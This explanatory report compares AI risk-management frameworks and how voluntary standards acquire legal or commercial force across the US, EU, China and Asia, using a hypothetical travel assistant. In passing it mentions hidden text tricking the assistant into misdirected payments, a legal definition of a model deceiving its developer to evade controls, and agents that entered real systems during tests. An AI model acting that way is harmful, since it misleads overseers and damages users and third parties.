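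The travel company faces a small version of the same problem. It planned to test the assistant before launch on copies of real requests, with the payment system disconnected. If somebody left one connection active, the test would buy real tickets, and little would prompt the assistant to stop. An engineer should first try a one-dollar payment from inside the test environment and make sure it fails. Somebody should then watch the company's bank account while the test runs and have the bank's emergency number ready.

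## Where the frameworks overlap and where they only appear to

The travel company now has a list of risks, limits for them, test results and a plan for incidents. Suppose it also wants to offer the assistant in Germany, South Korea, Japan and Singapore. Each country has its own texts on AI risk, and business customers may ask about international standards too. The company will want to reuse its existing records. Many of the matches between frameworks in published tables are weaker than they look, so reuse may be harder than the tables suggest.

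### The other frameworks a developer meets

#### ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It covers management systems, meaning the policies, roles, audits and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. FSI Agent Governance Framework's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Crosswalk* describes clauses 4 to 10 as the part an organisation can get certified against, with a set of control objectives in Annex A. Many firms already know the structure from ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO 27001, on information security.

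Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation writes an AI policy, assesses and treats its risks, and assesses the impact of its systems on people. It also audits itself, and its top managers review the results. The standard covers process, so it sets no minimum score for any model.

ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risk but is not a basis for certification. According to a matching table from NIST (2025), it covers leadership, an organisation's context, responsibilities, resources and consultation. China's AI risk-management standard, GB/T 46347, draws on ISO/IEC 23894.

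#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding law, with separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products the EU already regulates apply from 2 August 2028. EU lawmakers postponed these rules in May 2026, partly because the supporting standards were late.

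The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, with three chapters. The European Commission says the transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of such models, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few with the most advanced models. The transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is much more demanding. Before placing a model on the market, a developer that signs the chapter sends the EU's AI Office a report on how it identified, analysed and reduced the most serious risks. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, adds that the developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five to report a serious cybersecurity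 breach. The developer also assigns four responsibilities for risk, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

Accounts differ on the legal benefit of signing. Georgetown's CSET wrote that regulators would presume a signatory to be complying with the Act. The European Parliament's researchers write that only "harmonised" standards, which European bodies draft at the Commission's request, can create that presumption, and that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The researchers' account is more recent, so a developer should probably rely on it.

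The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, including prEN 18228, a draft European standard on risk management. Under the May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a provider keeps a risk management file with its records and test plan, and considers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The provider also sets criteria for how much risk may remain, but the draft does not fix an acceptable level.

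DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition, was open for public comment from 11 September to 11 November 2026. Comments may come too late to change the first version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the consultation goes well, with drafters addressing comments in the next version. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how these bodies write AI standards.

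EN 18286, on quality management, is the only harmonised AI standard available so far. The EU published its reference in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

#### South Korea, Japan and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and is also binding. Its main duties concern "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care and hiring. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim lists these duties as a risk management plan, a plan for explaining the AI, measures to protect users, human supervision, and documentation kept for five years. The operator must also post the main points of its plans and the supervisors' contact details on its premises or website, but may leave out trade secrets.

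Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that operators must "make efforts" to assess the effects of high-impact AI on fundamental rights, which is weaker than a duty to assess them. The Act also sets further duties for very large models. Cooley gives the threshold as 10²⁶ floating-point operations of training computation, while the US International Trade Administration also mentions state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. A developer just above the computation threshold would need to check whether exceeding it is enough for these duties to apply.

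Japan has chosen guidance without legal force. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), now in version 1.2, suggests that companies that develop, provide or use AI match their precautions to the probability and impact of harm. An appendix covers how to put the principles into practice. The ministry's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2”* (2026) describes a checklist and a worksheet, in Japanese only, which each company adapts to its own business. The company decides who will be responsible for the worksheet before using it, then enters a date for the next review.

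Singapore's AI Verify is a voluntary testing framework with its own software, published by IMDA, which also produced the country's separate guidance on agents. It covers 11 principles, including fairness, robustness and data governance. A company using it runs standardised tests and answers questions about its own procedures.

### How a crosswalk is made

A crosswalk is a table that matches the provisions of one framework with those of another. People make one by reading both texts and judging which passages cover the same subject, without testing a system or looking at a company's records.

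NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* has twelve entries and credits nine of them to other organisations. NIST checks that a submission describes the AI RMF accurately but does not endorse the other framework. It also warns that neither text necessarily covers everything in the other. No entry concerns a Chinese document. The only one on the EU's AI Act dates from January 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and the Korean entry covers a guidebook, not the AI Basic Act.

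#### Three crosswalks compared

Microsoft made the crosswalk between the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 that NIST hosts. It lists each AI RMF subcategory beside the ISO clauses that Microsoft considered relevant. Microsoft worked from the final draft of the ISO standard, not the published version, and made some errors. For example, the crosswalk labels clause B.2.2 "AI policy" in some rows and "Customers" in another. A company should therefore check any match against the published standard, which ISO sells.

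NIST and Japan's AI Safety Institute first compared terms, then concepts. NIST's *Crosswalk 1* sets the two countries' definitions side by side. *Crosswalk 2* takes 39 topics from the Playbook and lists the relevant American and Japanese passages for each, with a comment on any differences. This is the most informative of the three methods because it gives some indication of how good each match is. For example, both texts deal with the end of a system's life, but NIST focuses on shutting the system down safely and Japan on what to tell the people affected.

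However, 33 of the 39 comments read "No differences noted", and according to a footnote, differences may still exist. One such topic is risk tolerance, where the comparison matches seven American subcategories with a single Japanese section. In the current outline of the Japanese appendix, that section is about setting goals for AI governance. The travel company could adopt a goal such as earning its customers' trust without deciding how many wrong bookings it would accept. The comparison also uses the Japanese guidelines of April 2024, which Japan has since revised.

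How useful the crosswalks with Singapore are depends on their level of detail. NIST (2023) matched the 19 broad categories of the AI RMF with AI Verify. The category on evaluating trustworthiness matches items under 11 of AI Verify's 12 headings, so a company learns little more from it than that both frameworks are about trustworthy AI. The more precise 2025 version, from NIST (2025) and IMDA, matches individual actions in the Generative AI Profile. However, it gives only code numbers, and one AI Verify item, Accountability 9.10.1, appears beside 19 different actions, so a company with good evidence for that item has not necessarily carried out all 19.

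The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* presents the 2023 table as a guide to how adopting one framework can help meet the criteria of the other. Adopting one can help, but it is not enough on its own to meet the other's criteria.

#### What a match can mean

Some matching requirements can be met with a single document. The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 both call for clear roles and responsibilities, and Microsoft matches the two passages. If the travel company has written down who approves changes to the payment feature and who can switch it off, it can show the same page to a customer who follows either text.

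Other matches lead to related evidence that needs more work before it can serve both frameworks. Microsoft matches NIST's inventory of AI systems with ISO clauses on data, tools, computing resources and staff. A list of servers and datasets would help someone compile the inventory, but the list might omit the old hotel-ranking model.

A few matches have almost no basis, and at least one obvious match is missing. NIST's entry on documenting test sets, metrics and tools is matched with three sensible ISO clauses, but also with "Communication of incidents". An email telling customers about a data leak does not record which hotel pages the team used in its tests. The entry on evaluating security and resilience has seven matches, but they don't include the ISO clause on verification and validation, where a security test would most obviously belong.

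The company can check a match by imagining an assessor who knows only the second framework. If the assessor would accept the document unchanged, the evidence is the same. If the assessor would ask for another column, a different sample or a signature, the match is partial.

### Ten pieces of evidence compared

The table applies that check to ten records. "Same" means the record is roughly what the framework calls for, "partial" means the company would have to add or change something, and "absent" means the framework has no real equivalent. The Chinese column includes recommended standards, drafts and binding rules, and the EU column combines the Code with prEN 18228. The ratings are judgements, and an auditor could reasonably dispute some of them.

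| Record | AI RMF | Chinese documents | ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 | EU Code and prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk list with probability and severity | Same | Partial | Same | Partial |
| The company's own limit for each risk | Same | Partial | Same | Partial |
| Origin of training data | Partial | Same | Same | Partial |
| Test plan and full results | Same | Partial | Same | Same |
| Pass rates for a fixed list of content risks | Absent | Same | Absent | Absent |
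| Names and duties of responsible people | Same | Partial | Same | Partial |
| Log of the system's actions | Partial | Partial | Same | Partial |
| Monitoring plan after release | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Incident plan with an authority and a deadline | Partial | Same | Partial | Same |
| Internal audit and management review | Partial | Partial | Same | Partial |

The AI RMF and the ISO/IEC standards are the closest pair, since both let the company set its own limits and choose its own tests. Every record in the table that fully serves the AI RMF also serves the ISO/IEC standards, so a company that has followed the AI RMF carefully would mainly need to add audits, management reviews and better logs to meet them.

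"Partial" covers several kinds of gap. For the risk list, the Chinese standard adds 31 risks that the company might not have thought relevant, while prEN 18228 covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For limits, prEN 18228 also requires the provider to judge all the remaining risks together, because risks that are acceptable individually may together make a product unacceptable. For responsible people, a Chinese assessment report needs signatures, while the EU's Code requires four separate responsibilities.

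The monitoring plan is the only record that is the same throughout, though the company would have to watch for different things in different countries, such as illegal content in China.

### False matches

#### "Safety"

NIST's comparison shows that safety in the Japanese guidelines includes accuracy, reliability and robustness, which NIST puts under a different characteristic. In China, safety also covers political content.

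Suppose a customer asks the travel assistant which countries in East Asia she can visit without a visa, and its list includes Taiwan. If the visa rules are right, an American tester would have no safety problem to report, but a Chinese assessor could well count the answer as a threat to national unity. A record that this answer passed a safety test might then be correct in the American file and wrong in the Chinese one.

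Conversely, the Chinese content test would miss a hijacked payment. The company should therefore name the specific harm in each record, such as "payments to the wrong account" or "illegal political content", and avoid "safety" as a heading.

#### A test plan and a pass rate

The detailed record of the travel company's November test fits the AI RMF well and would be a good start for the test plan in prEN 18228.

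The company's results on hijacked payments do not meet the Chinese pass rate, which is for content. The company showed its assistant 1,000 pages and the Chinese procedure uses samples of 1,000 questions, but the two tests have nothing else in common. To get a score for content, the company has to write the questions and run another test.

Passing the Chinese test would not satisfy NIST's AI RMF either, because the test questions are so unlike what travellers ask. The company would also have to explain why it accepts up to 10% bad answers, since under the AI RMF the company sets that limit itself.

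A developer can reuse the method. The same staff and software can run both tests, and the same report template can record the model version, settings, every attempt and the confidence interval.

#### A certificate and a model

Suppose a hotel chain wants to put the travel assistant on its website and asks the developer for proof that the assistant is safe. The developer sends an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. This is good evidence that the developer has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities and checks its own work, but it does not show how often the assistant pays the wrong account.

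A management system covers how an organisation works, so the certificate can stay valid while the product changes. If the auditor visited in May and the supplier replaced the language model in June, the company's procedures may be as good as before, but nobody knows yet whether hidden text can mislead the new model. The organisation also defines the scope of its management system, so a certificate could in principle cover the company's software for screening job applicants and leave out the assistant.

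The hotel chain should therefore ask what the certificate covers and request test results for the version it will use. The certificate is still useful, because a company without regular reviews is less likely to repeat those tests after an update. China's GB/T 46347 makes this confusion less likely because it grades products separately.

#### Risk to whom

Companies often keep a register of risks to themselves, such as fines, lost sales and bad publicity. CEN-CENELEC's draft concerns harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and is explicitly not for "managing risk faced by organizations". If the travel company's terms of service make customers pay for wrong bookings, those bookings may cost the company almost nothing and rank near the bottom of its register, even though the customers' losses are the same as before.

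It is unclear whether prEN 18228 covers a purely financial loss. The draft counts damage to property when it can affect health, safety or fundamental rights. A stolen payment might qualify because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, but the drafters may not have meant to include a loss as small as a $150 booking. Either way, the company should keep the risk on its main list and mark which legal texts clearly cover it.

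#### Who the "provider" is

The word "provider" is similarly confusing. In Japan, an AI provider builds AI into a product or service, while the company that trained the underlying model is a developer. In the EU, both can be providers, the first of a system and the second of a model. A travel company that looks up the duties of "providers" in the EU's Code could spend weeks on a model report that its supplier should write.

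### One evidence file for the travel assistant

The company can still avoid keeping six separate files. It could build a common core from records that are useful everywhere:

- what the assistant is for, what it should not do, and which components come from other firms
- the list of risks, including who could suffer each harm and how badly
- the limit for each risk, with the date on which the company set it
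- test plans and the results of every run, by version
- the register of the assistant's permissions, and logs of what it did
- who is responsible for each decision, and which risks they accepted
- the monitoring plan, the emergency stop and the incident plan

It would then add what each country or customer needs:

| For | Additions |
|---|---|
| United States | An index by AI RMF subcategory, and a list of risks the company cannot measure |
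| China | Question banks and results for the 31 risks, refusal tests, proof of where training data came from, annotation rules, a signed assessment report, a risk grade, and contacts for reporting an incident within four hours |
| European Union | A note on why the assistant is not high-risk, a notice that users are dealing with AI, and the supplier's model documentation |
| South Korea | A note on why the assistant is not high-impact, a notice about generative AI, and the name of a local representative if one is necessary |
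| Japan | The completed checklist and worksheet, with a review date |
| Singapore | Answers to the AI Verify questions and results from its tests |
| Customers who want ISO/IEC 42001 | Internal audits, management reviews and the scope of the certificate |

China requires by far the most additions. The European and Korean entries are short because a travel assistant probably falls outside the high-risk and high-impact categories. If the company later sold the same technology to screen job applicants, it would need a full risk management file for Europe and the five-year records for Korea. The notes explaining the classification are therefore worth writing carefully and rereading whenever the product changes.

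#### Keeping the core accurate

The core works only if it describes one system. If the company uses a different language model in China, its American results on hijacked payments do not apply there, and it has to repeat the test. The company can reuse the risk list, the limit and the 1,000 hotel pages, apart from translating them. Each result should show the country and the model version so that nobody reports one model's better result for the other.

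Some requirements that seem to conflict are compatible. A company can follow both Korea's five-year retention rule and the Chinese practice guide's advice to destroy a retired system's data. The Korean rule covers documents about safety measures, which the Chinese guide lets a company keep if it needs them. The company can delete the customer conversations and keep the test report, provided the report does not quote the conversations.

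The company could prepare a single incident form with the time, the version, what happened, who was harmed and what it has done so far. It could then meet China's four-hour deadline everywhere. That would be stricter than necessary in most places, but employees would not have to work out which deadline applies during an incident. The EU Code's deadlines of two and five days apply to the model's developer, so the form should also include the supplier's emergency number.

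The company should send each recipient only the records it needs. Chinese officials need the question banks, the hotel chain needs the results for its version, and neither needs the customer logs. Adding a small index that shows who may see each record prevents the expensive mistake of sending records to the wrong people.

### Whether the frameworks should converge

The most common argument for bringing the frameworks closer together is that it would cut compliance costs. ZDNET's *Singapore and US sync up on AI governance* reports that the two governments made their crosswalk partly to lower the cost of meeting multiple requirements. This matters most to small companies. If each additional country adds three weeks of paperwork for one employee, five would add 15 weeks. A large developer would barely notice, but a firm of ten people might not be able to spare the time. The paperwork also leaves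 less time for testing.

Common definitions would also help the authorities. At present, one country may record a hijacked payment as a cybersecurity incident, another may record it as an AI incident, and a third may not record it at all. As a result, nobody can add up the reports or see that the same trick is spreading.

One reason to keep the differences is that some of them are deliberate. NIST notes that perceptions of fairness differ among cultures, and prEN 18228 has an annex on how the protection of fundamental rights varies. Japan chose guidance without legal force partly because it feared that detailed obligations might inhibit innovation. The disagreement over political content is much deeper. A common list of harms would have to include subversion or leave it out, and neither China nor the United States is likely to give way. It would also not be good for users elsewhere if a travel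 assistant's answers about Taiwan had to satisfy Chinese officials to pass an international test.

A single standard could also be weak. Governments that disagree about limits can usually agree on procedures, so the common text would probably resemble ISO/IEC 42001, which requires many reviews but sets no pass marks. Writing it would be slow too. The Commission asked for European standards on high-risk AI in May 2023 and had only one by October 2026, even though EU countries already share a law.

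By working separately, countries and agencies have come up with ideas that a common committee might have missed. If they had all used one test from the start, they would all have missed the same problems. China tests whether a model refuses too much as well as too little, NIST runs models on data that developers have never seen, and Singapore asks whether an agent's actions can be undone.

Governments therefore gain most from agreeing on the form of the evidence, and least from agreeing on limits and lists of harms. They could agree on what a test report contains, such as the model version, the sample size, every attempt and the confidence interval, without agreeing on which questions to ask or what score is good enough. Incident reports would be an even better place to start, because a travel firm in Seoul could learn from a report of a hijacked payment in Munich without either government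 changing its position.

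## How voluntary standards gain legal and commercial force

Federal law does not require companies to follow the AI RMF, but a company that ignores it may be unable to use a legal defence in a Texas court or may fail a customer's checks. Lawmakers and buyers have attached these consequences to voluntary guidance from NIST and others. In China, a provider must show officials its test results before it launches a public chatbot.

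### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it followed a named standard. Texas has a narrow one in *H.B. No. 149*, in force since January 2026. The law bans a short list of practices, such as deploying AI in a way that intentionally encourages suicide or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully by race, sex, religion or disability. Unequal outcomes alone do not prove that intent.

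Suppose a manager at the travel company tells the assistant to hide certain hotels from customers with Arabic names. The case could go like this:

1. A customer complains through the Texas attorney general's website. Customers cannot sue under this law themselves.
2. The attorney general can demand a description of the assistant's purpose, data, known limitations and monitoring, along with the metrics the company uses. Most of this is already in the company's evidence file.
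3. If the attorney general finds a violation, the company gets written notice and 60 days to fix it. It has to send documents showing how it did so, and change its internal policies.
4. If the company does nothing, the attorney general can sue. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable, and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for one that continues.
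5. The company is not liable if it discovered the violation through outside feedback, testing, state agencies' guidelines or an internal review. An internal review counts only if the company "substantially complies" with NIST's latest Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

If a red-team test had uncovered the manager's instruction, the company could use the defence without having read any of NIST's guidance, so the Profile matters less than it first seems to.

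Substantial compliance is also hard to define for a text with no pass marks. NIST (2023) lets organisations select from the AI RMF's categories and subcategories, and the Profile is just as flexible. A company that carried out ten of the suggested actions could argue that it had used the Profile as intended, and the attorney general could reply that ten was too few. The company would have a better case if it had recorded at the time why it skipped the others.

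Because the defence refers to the most recent version of the Profile, NIST can change what the defence requires without a vote by the Texas legislature. If NIST removed the entry on harmful bias, a company could comply with the Profile while paying less attention to discrimination, one of the main things the Texas law prohibits.

H.B. 149 does not help the company much with the assistant's most likely failures, such as a hijacked payment or a wrong airport. Nobody at the company intends these failures, so they would not normally violate the law, and its defence applies only to actions brought under it.

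#### What happened to Colorado's law

Colorado's original AI Act, passed in May 2024, would have given standards a larger role. It covered "high-risk" systems, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists impact assessments and risk-management programmes among the act's requirements. The act named the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as models for those programmes.

Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April 2026, arguing that the act's provisions on diversity violated equal protection. LawFuel reports that this was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. On 27 April, a federal magistrate judge froze enforcement, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

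Colorado's new AI law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that lawmakers dropped the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but kept duties on transparency and record-keeping. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation.

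Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will still use AI standards to demonstrate reasonable care. They may well do so, because a recognised standard is useful in any dispute about whether a company was careless. But unlike the 2024 act, the replacement does not require a risk-management programme, so following the AI RMF helps companies less in Colorado than it would have under the earlier law.

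### Compulsory disclosure in California and New York

California and New York regulate the few companies that train the largest models. New York defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. California uses the same thresholds. The travel company is far below them, though the supplier of its language model may not be.

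The California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025), part of SB 53, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The developer still chooses which standards to use, and could apparently explain that it had considered the AI RMF and adopted very little of it.

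Voluntary guidance gains legal force from a developer's duty to follow the text it publishes. Suppose a developer chooses to promise in that text that it will test every new model's hacking ability using NIST's guidance on benchmarks and report the number of attempts. If it then skips the test to meet a launch date, it has broken California law, even though NIST's guidance remains voluntary.

This gives developers a reason to make weak promises, such as "We conduct appropriate testing," that are almost impossible to violate. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by *A. 9449*, addresses this by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same subjects. This requirement will help only if the state is willing to reject vague frameworks.

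| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
| Maximum penalty in a case by the attorney general | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

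The California figures come from two articles in the National Law Review. In both states, only the attorney general can bring these cases. New York's law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether a redaction hid a trade secret or an embarrassing test result.

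#### Which incidents count

New York defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model or from tampering with its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

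The break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026 probably would not have qualified, because the known harm, though serious for the companies affected, fell far short of 50 deaths. A regulator might have tried to apply the deception clause, but a model that ignores signs that its surroundings are real is not necessarily deceiving anyone.

Both states also exempt incident reports from their public records laws. New York plans to publish anonymised totals every year from 2028. Other developers may learn from these how many incidents occurred, but perhaps not enough to prevent similar ones.

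#### How federal guidance could become binding

New York's regulator can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting that developers may choose to follow instead of the state's own rule, provided the federal text is about as strict or stricter. A developer that opts in and then fails to comply with the federal text violates New York law. A voluntary NIST guide to incident reporting could therefore become enforceable in New York. California has a similar option, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

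#### New York's preparations

The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the act on 27 March 2026. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services opened a registration portal on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, though EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the unit was still hiring. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027 and help pay for oversight.

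The penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company in this group. Most will probably register anyway, because the state publishes the list and customers can see who is missing.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The government has to persuade a court, as it tried to do in Colorado, or Congress has to override the state law with a federal one, which is called pre-emption.

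Two drafts in Congress would have preempted state AI laws in different ways. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one, proposed in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Federal law would instead have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The ban on state laws would probably block much of the California and New York laws, but most of the Texas law might survive because it concerns what people use AI for.

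Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a stronger draft that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A duty of care could give voluntary standards more force than any of the state laws does, because a court deciding whether a developer was careful would look for a description of what careful developers do, and the AI RMF is the obvious one.

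When the Texas governor signed H.B. 149 in June 2025, he told state agencies to protect federal funding if federal law eventually barred states from enforcing AI rules, according to the signing statement printed with the Legislature's text of the bill. Companies therefore have to prepare for state laws that may not last. But a developer that waited for Congress would be taking a considerable risk, because New York was still building its enforcement team in November.

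### Assessment and filing in China

China's 2023 measures on generative AI are binding, but contain no test scores. A provider whose public service could shape public opinion or mobilise people has to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. TC260's documents fill in what a satisfactory assessment looks like. The travel company would go through these steps:

1. It decides whether the duty applies. An assistant that answers the public's questions about places and politics could easily fall under it.
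2. It runs the tests in GB/T 45654.
3. It submits the signed assessment report and its attachments.
4. Officials review the file and can put their own questions to the assistant.
5. If they are not satisfied, the company has to correct the problem before it can complete the filing. If it launches anyway, the authorities can order it to suspend the service.

Companies may use alternative measures, but most will find it easier to run the 1,000-question test than to persuade officials that a different one is just as good. This makes the recommended standard nearly compulsory for this type of service.

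Chambers and Partners' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* describes a system that moves quickly from broad principles to enforceable technical rules. China sometimes makes the standard itself binding. For AI-generated content, official measures and a mandatory national standard together require visible labels and hidden ones that software can read.

Framework 3.0 is less closely tied to the law, since no filing rule depends on it. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it optional but says regulators could use it to assess companies. In the interview reproduced by 杭州网, he concludes that companies should assess themselves against it first, and adds that customers will trust those that follow it voluntarily. He also thinks safeguards should tighten or loosen as the risk changes, so a regulator who took his advice would expect less of a recipe chatbot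 than of an agent that makes payments.

Wen spoke two days after the framework came out and gave no example of a regulator using it this way. His prediction is believable, though, because TC260-003 was also a technical document without the force of law, and it became the practical test for registering a chatbot. A company that ignored Framework 3.0 because it is voluntary might later have to explain that decision to an inspector.

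### Presumption of conformity in Europe

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements, and harmonised standards supply the details. Once CEN and CENELEC finish a standard, the European Commission checks it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's official journal. Authorities then presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can still show that a particular system falls short, but the company does not have to defend its whole method.

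If the travel company adapts its technology to screen job applicants, a high-risk use, it will need a quality management system and a risk management system by 2 December 2027. It can follow EN 18286 for quality management and get the presumption of conformity. For risk management, it can use the draft prEN 18228 as a guide, but if an inspector objects, it will have to argue from the broad wording of the Act. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be useful evidence but would not create a presumption either.

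Delays in harmonised standards are expensive, especially for a small company that cannot pay lawyers to interpret every article of the law. They also affect who checks some biometric systems. Providers can assess these systems themselves if they have applied harmonised standards, but need an outside body if those standards do not exist.

The larger effect was the postponement of the high-risk rules. Job applicants will wait 16 months longer for legal protection, partly because technical committees missed their deadlines. This arrangement is awkward because companies that benefit from a postponement also help write the standards. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing, which lets it stop a committee from holding up the law indefinitely.

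#### Enforcement against model developers

The rules for general-purpose models are further along, even though they have no harmonised standard. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that their agents had entered real systems during tests. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

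Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, a developer could face detailed duties for a model on sale but few for the same model a week earlier, when it might mistakenly attack someone's database during testing. The exemption makes more sense for research that stays inside the laboratory.

### Contracts, public purchasing and insurance

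A buyer can make any standard binding by putting it in a contract. In *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, Fisher Phillips expects suppliers to repeat their SB 53 disclosures in customer documents, and advises employers to ask suppliers whether they comply. In *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, Falcon Rappaport & Berkman similarly expects the law to affect most businesses through checks on suppliers rather than through direct regulation.

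If the travel company's supplier has to publish summaries of its risk assessments anyway, the company can ask it to promise in the contract that the summaries are accurate and that it will report relevant incidents within a day. A firm of ten people may not have the bargaining power to get that from a large developer, but a bank buying the same model probably would.

Public buyers can make a voluntary standard a requirement for winning contracts. For example, a ministry can limit a tender to companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which excludes other suppliers even though they have broken no law. This can spread a standard quickly, but a ministry that asks only for the certificate may still buy an unsafe product.

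Insurers can use standards to decide whom to cover and at what price. Suppose the travel company tells its insurer that customers must confirm every payment above $400, and an engineer later switches off that check. If criminals then steal $600,000, the insurer may refuse to pay because what the company told it was no longer true. The company's loss would exceed the maximum Texas penalty for a single violation that cannot be cured, even if no regulator took action.

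### How the routes compare

| Route | Who checks, and when | What failure costs | Is a paper policy enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas safe harbour | The attorney general, usually after a complaint, and then a court | $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, or up to $40,000 a day | No, the company must have discovered the violation |
| Disclosure in California and New York | The attorney general, with reports going to state offices | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations in New York | Only if the company follows it |
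| Chinese filing | Officials before launch, and inspectors afterwards | No lawful launch, or suspension of the service | No, officials expect test results |
| European harmonised standards | Usually the company first, then the authorities | Loss of the presumption, and possibly a fine | Partly, for standards on management |
| Contracts and insurance | The buyer or insurer, before signing or after a loss | A lost sale, damages or a refused claim | It depends on how closely they look |

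New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion earns that in less than an hour, so the penalty would hardly affect its budget. The European maximum of 3% of revenue would be $300 million, or about 11 days of revenue. A Chinese refusal could end all the company's sales in that market, which is a much stronger reason to prepare the evidence carefully.

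China also checks before launch, whereas in California and New York a developer that breaks its commitments faces consequences only if somebody notices. Outsiders can see when a framework is missing from a website, but only an employee would know that a team ran 20 of the 50 tests it had promised. California's SB 53 bans retaliation against staff who report safety risks or violations, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel. These protections may do more than a larger fine would to make developers follow their published frameworks.

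## Evidence on whether standards change what developers do

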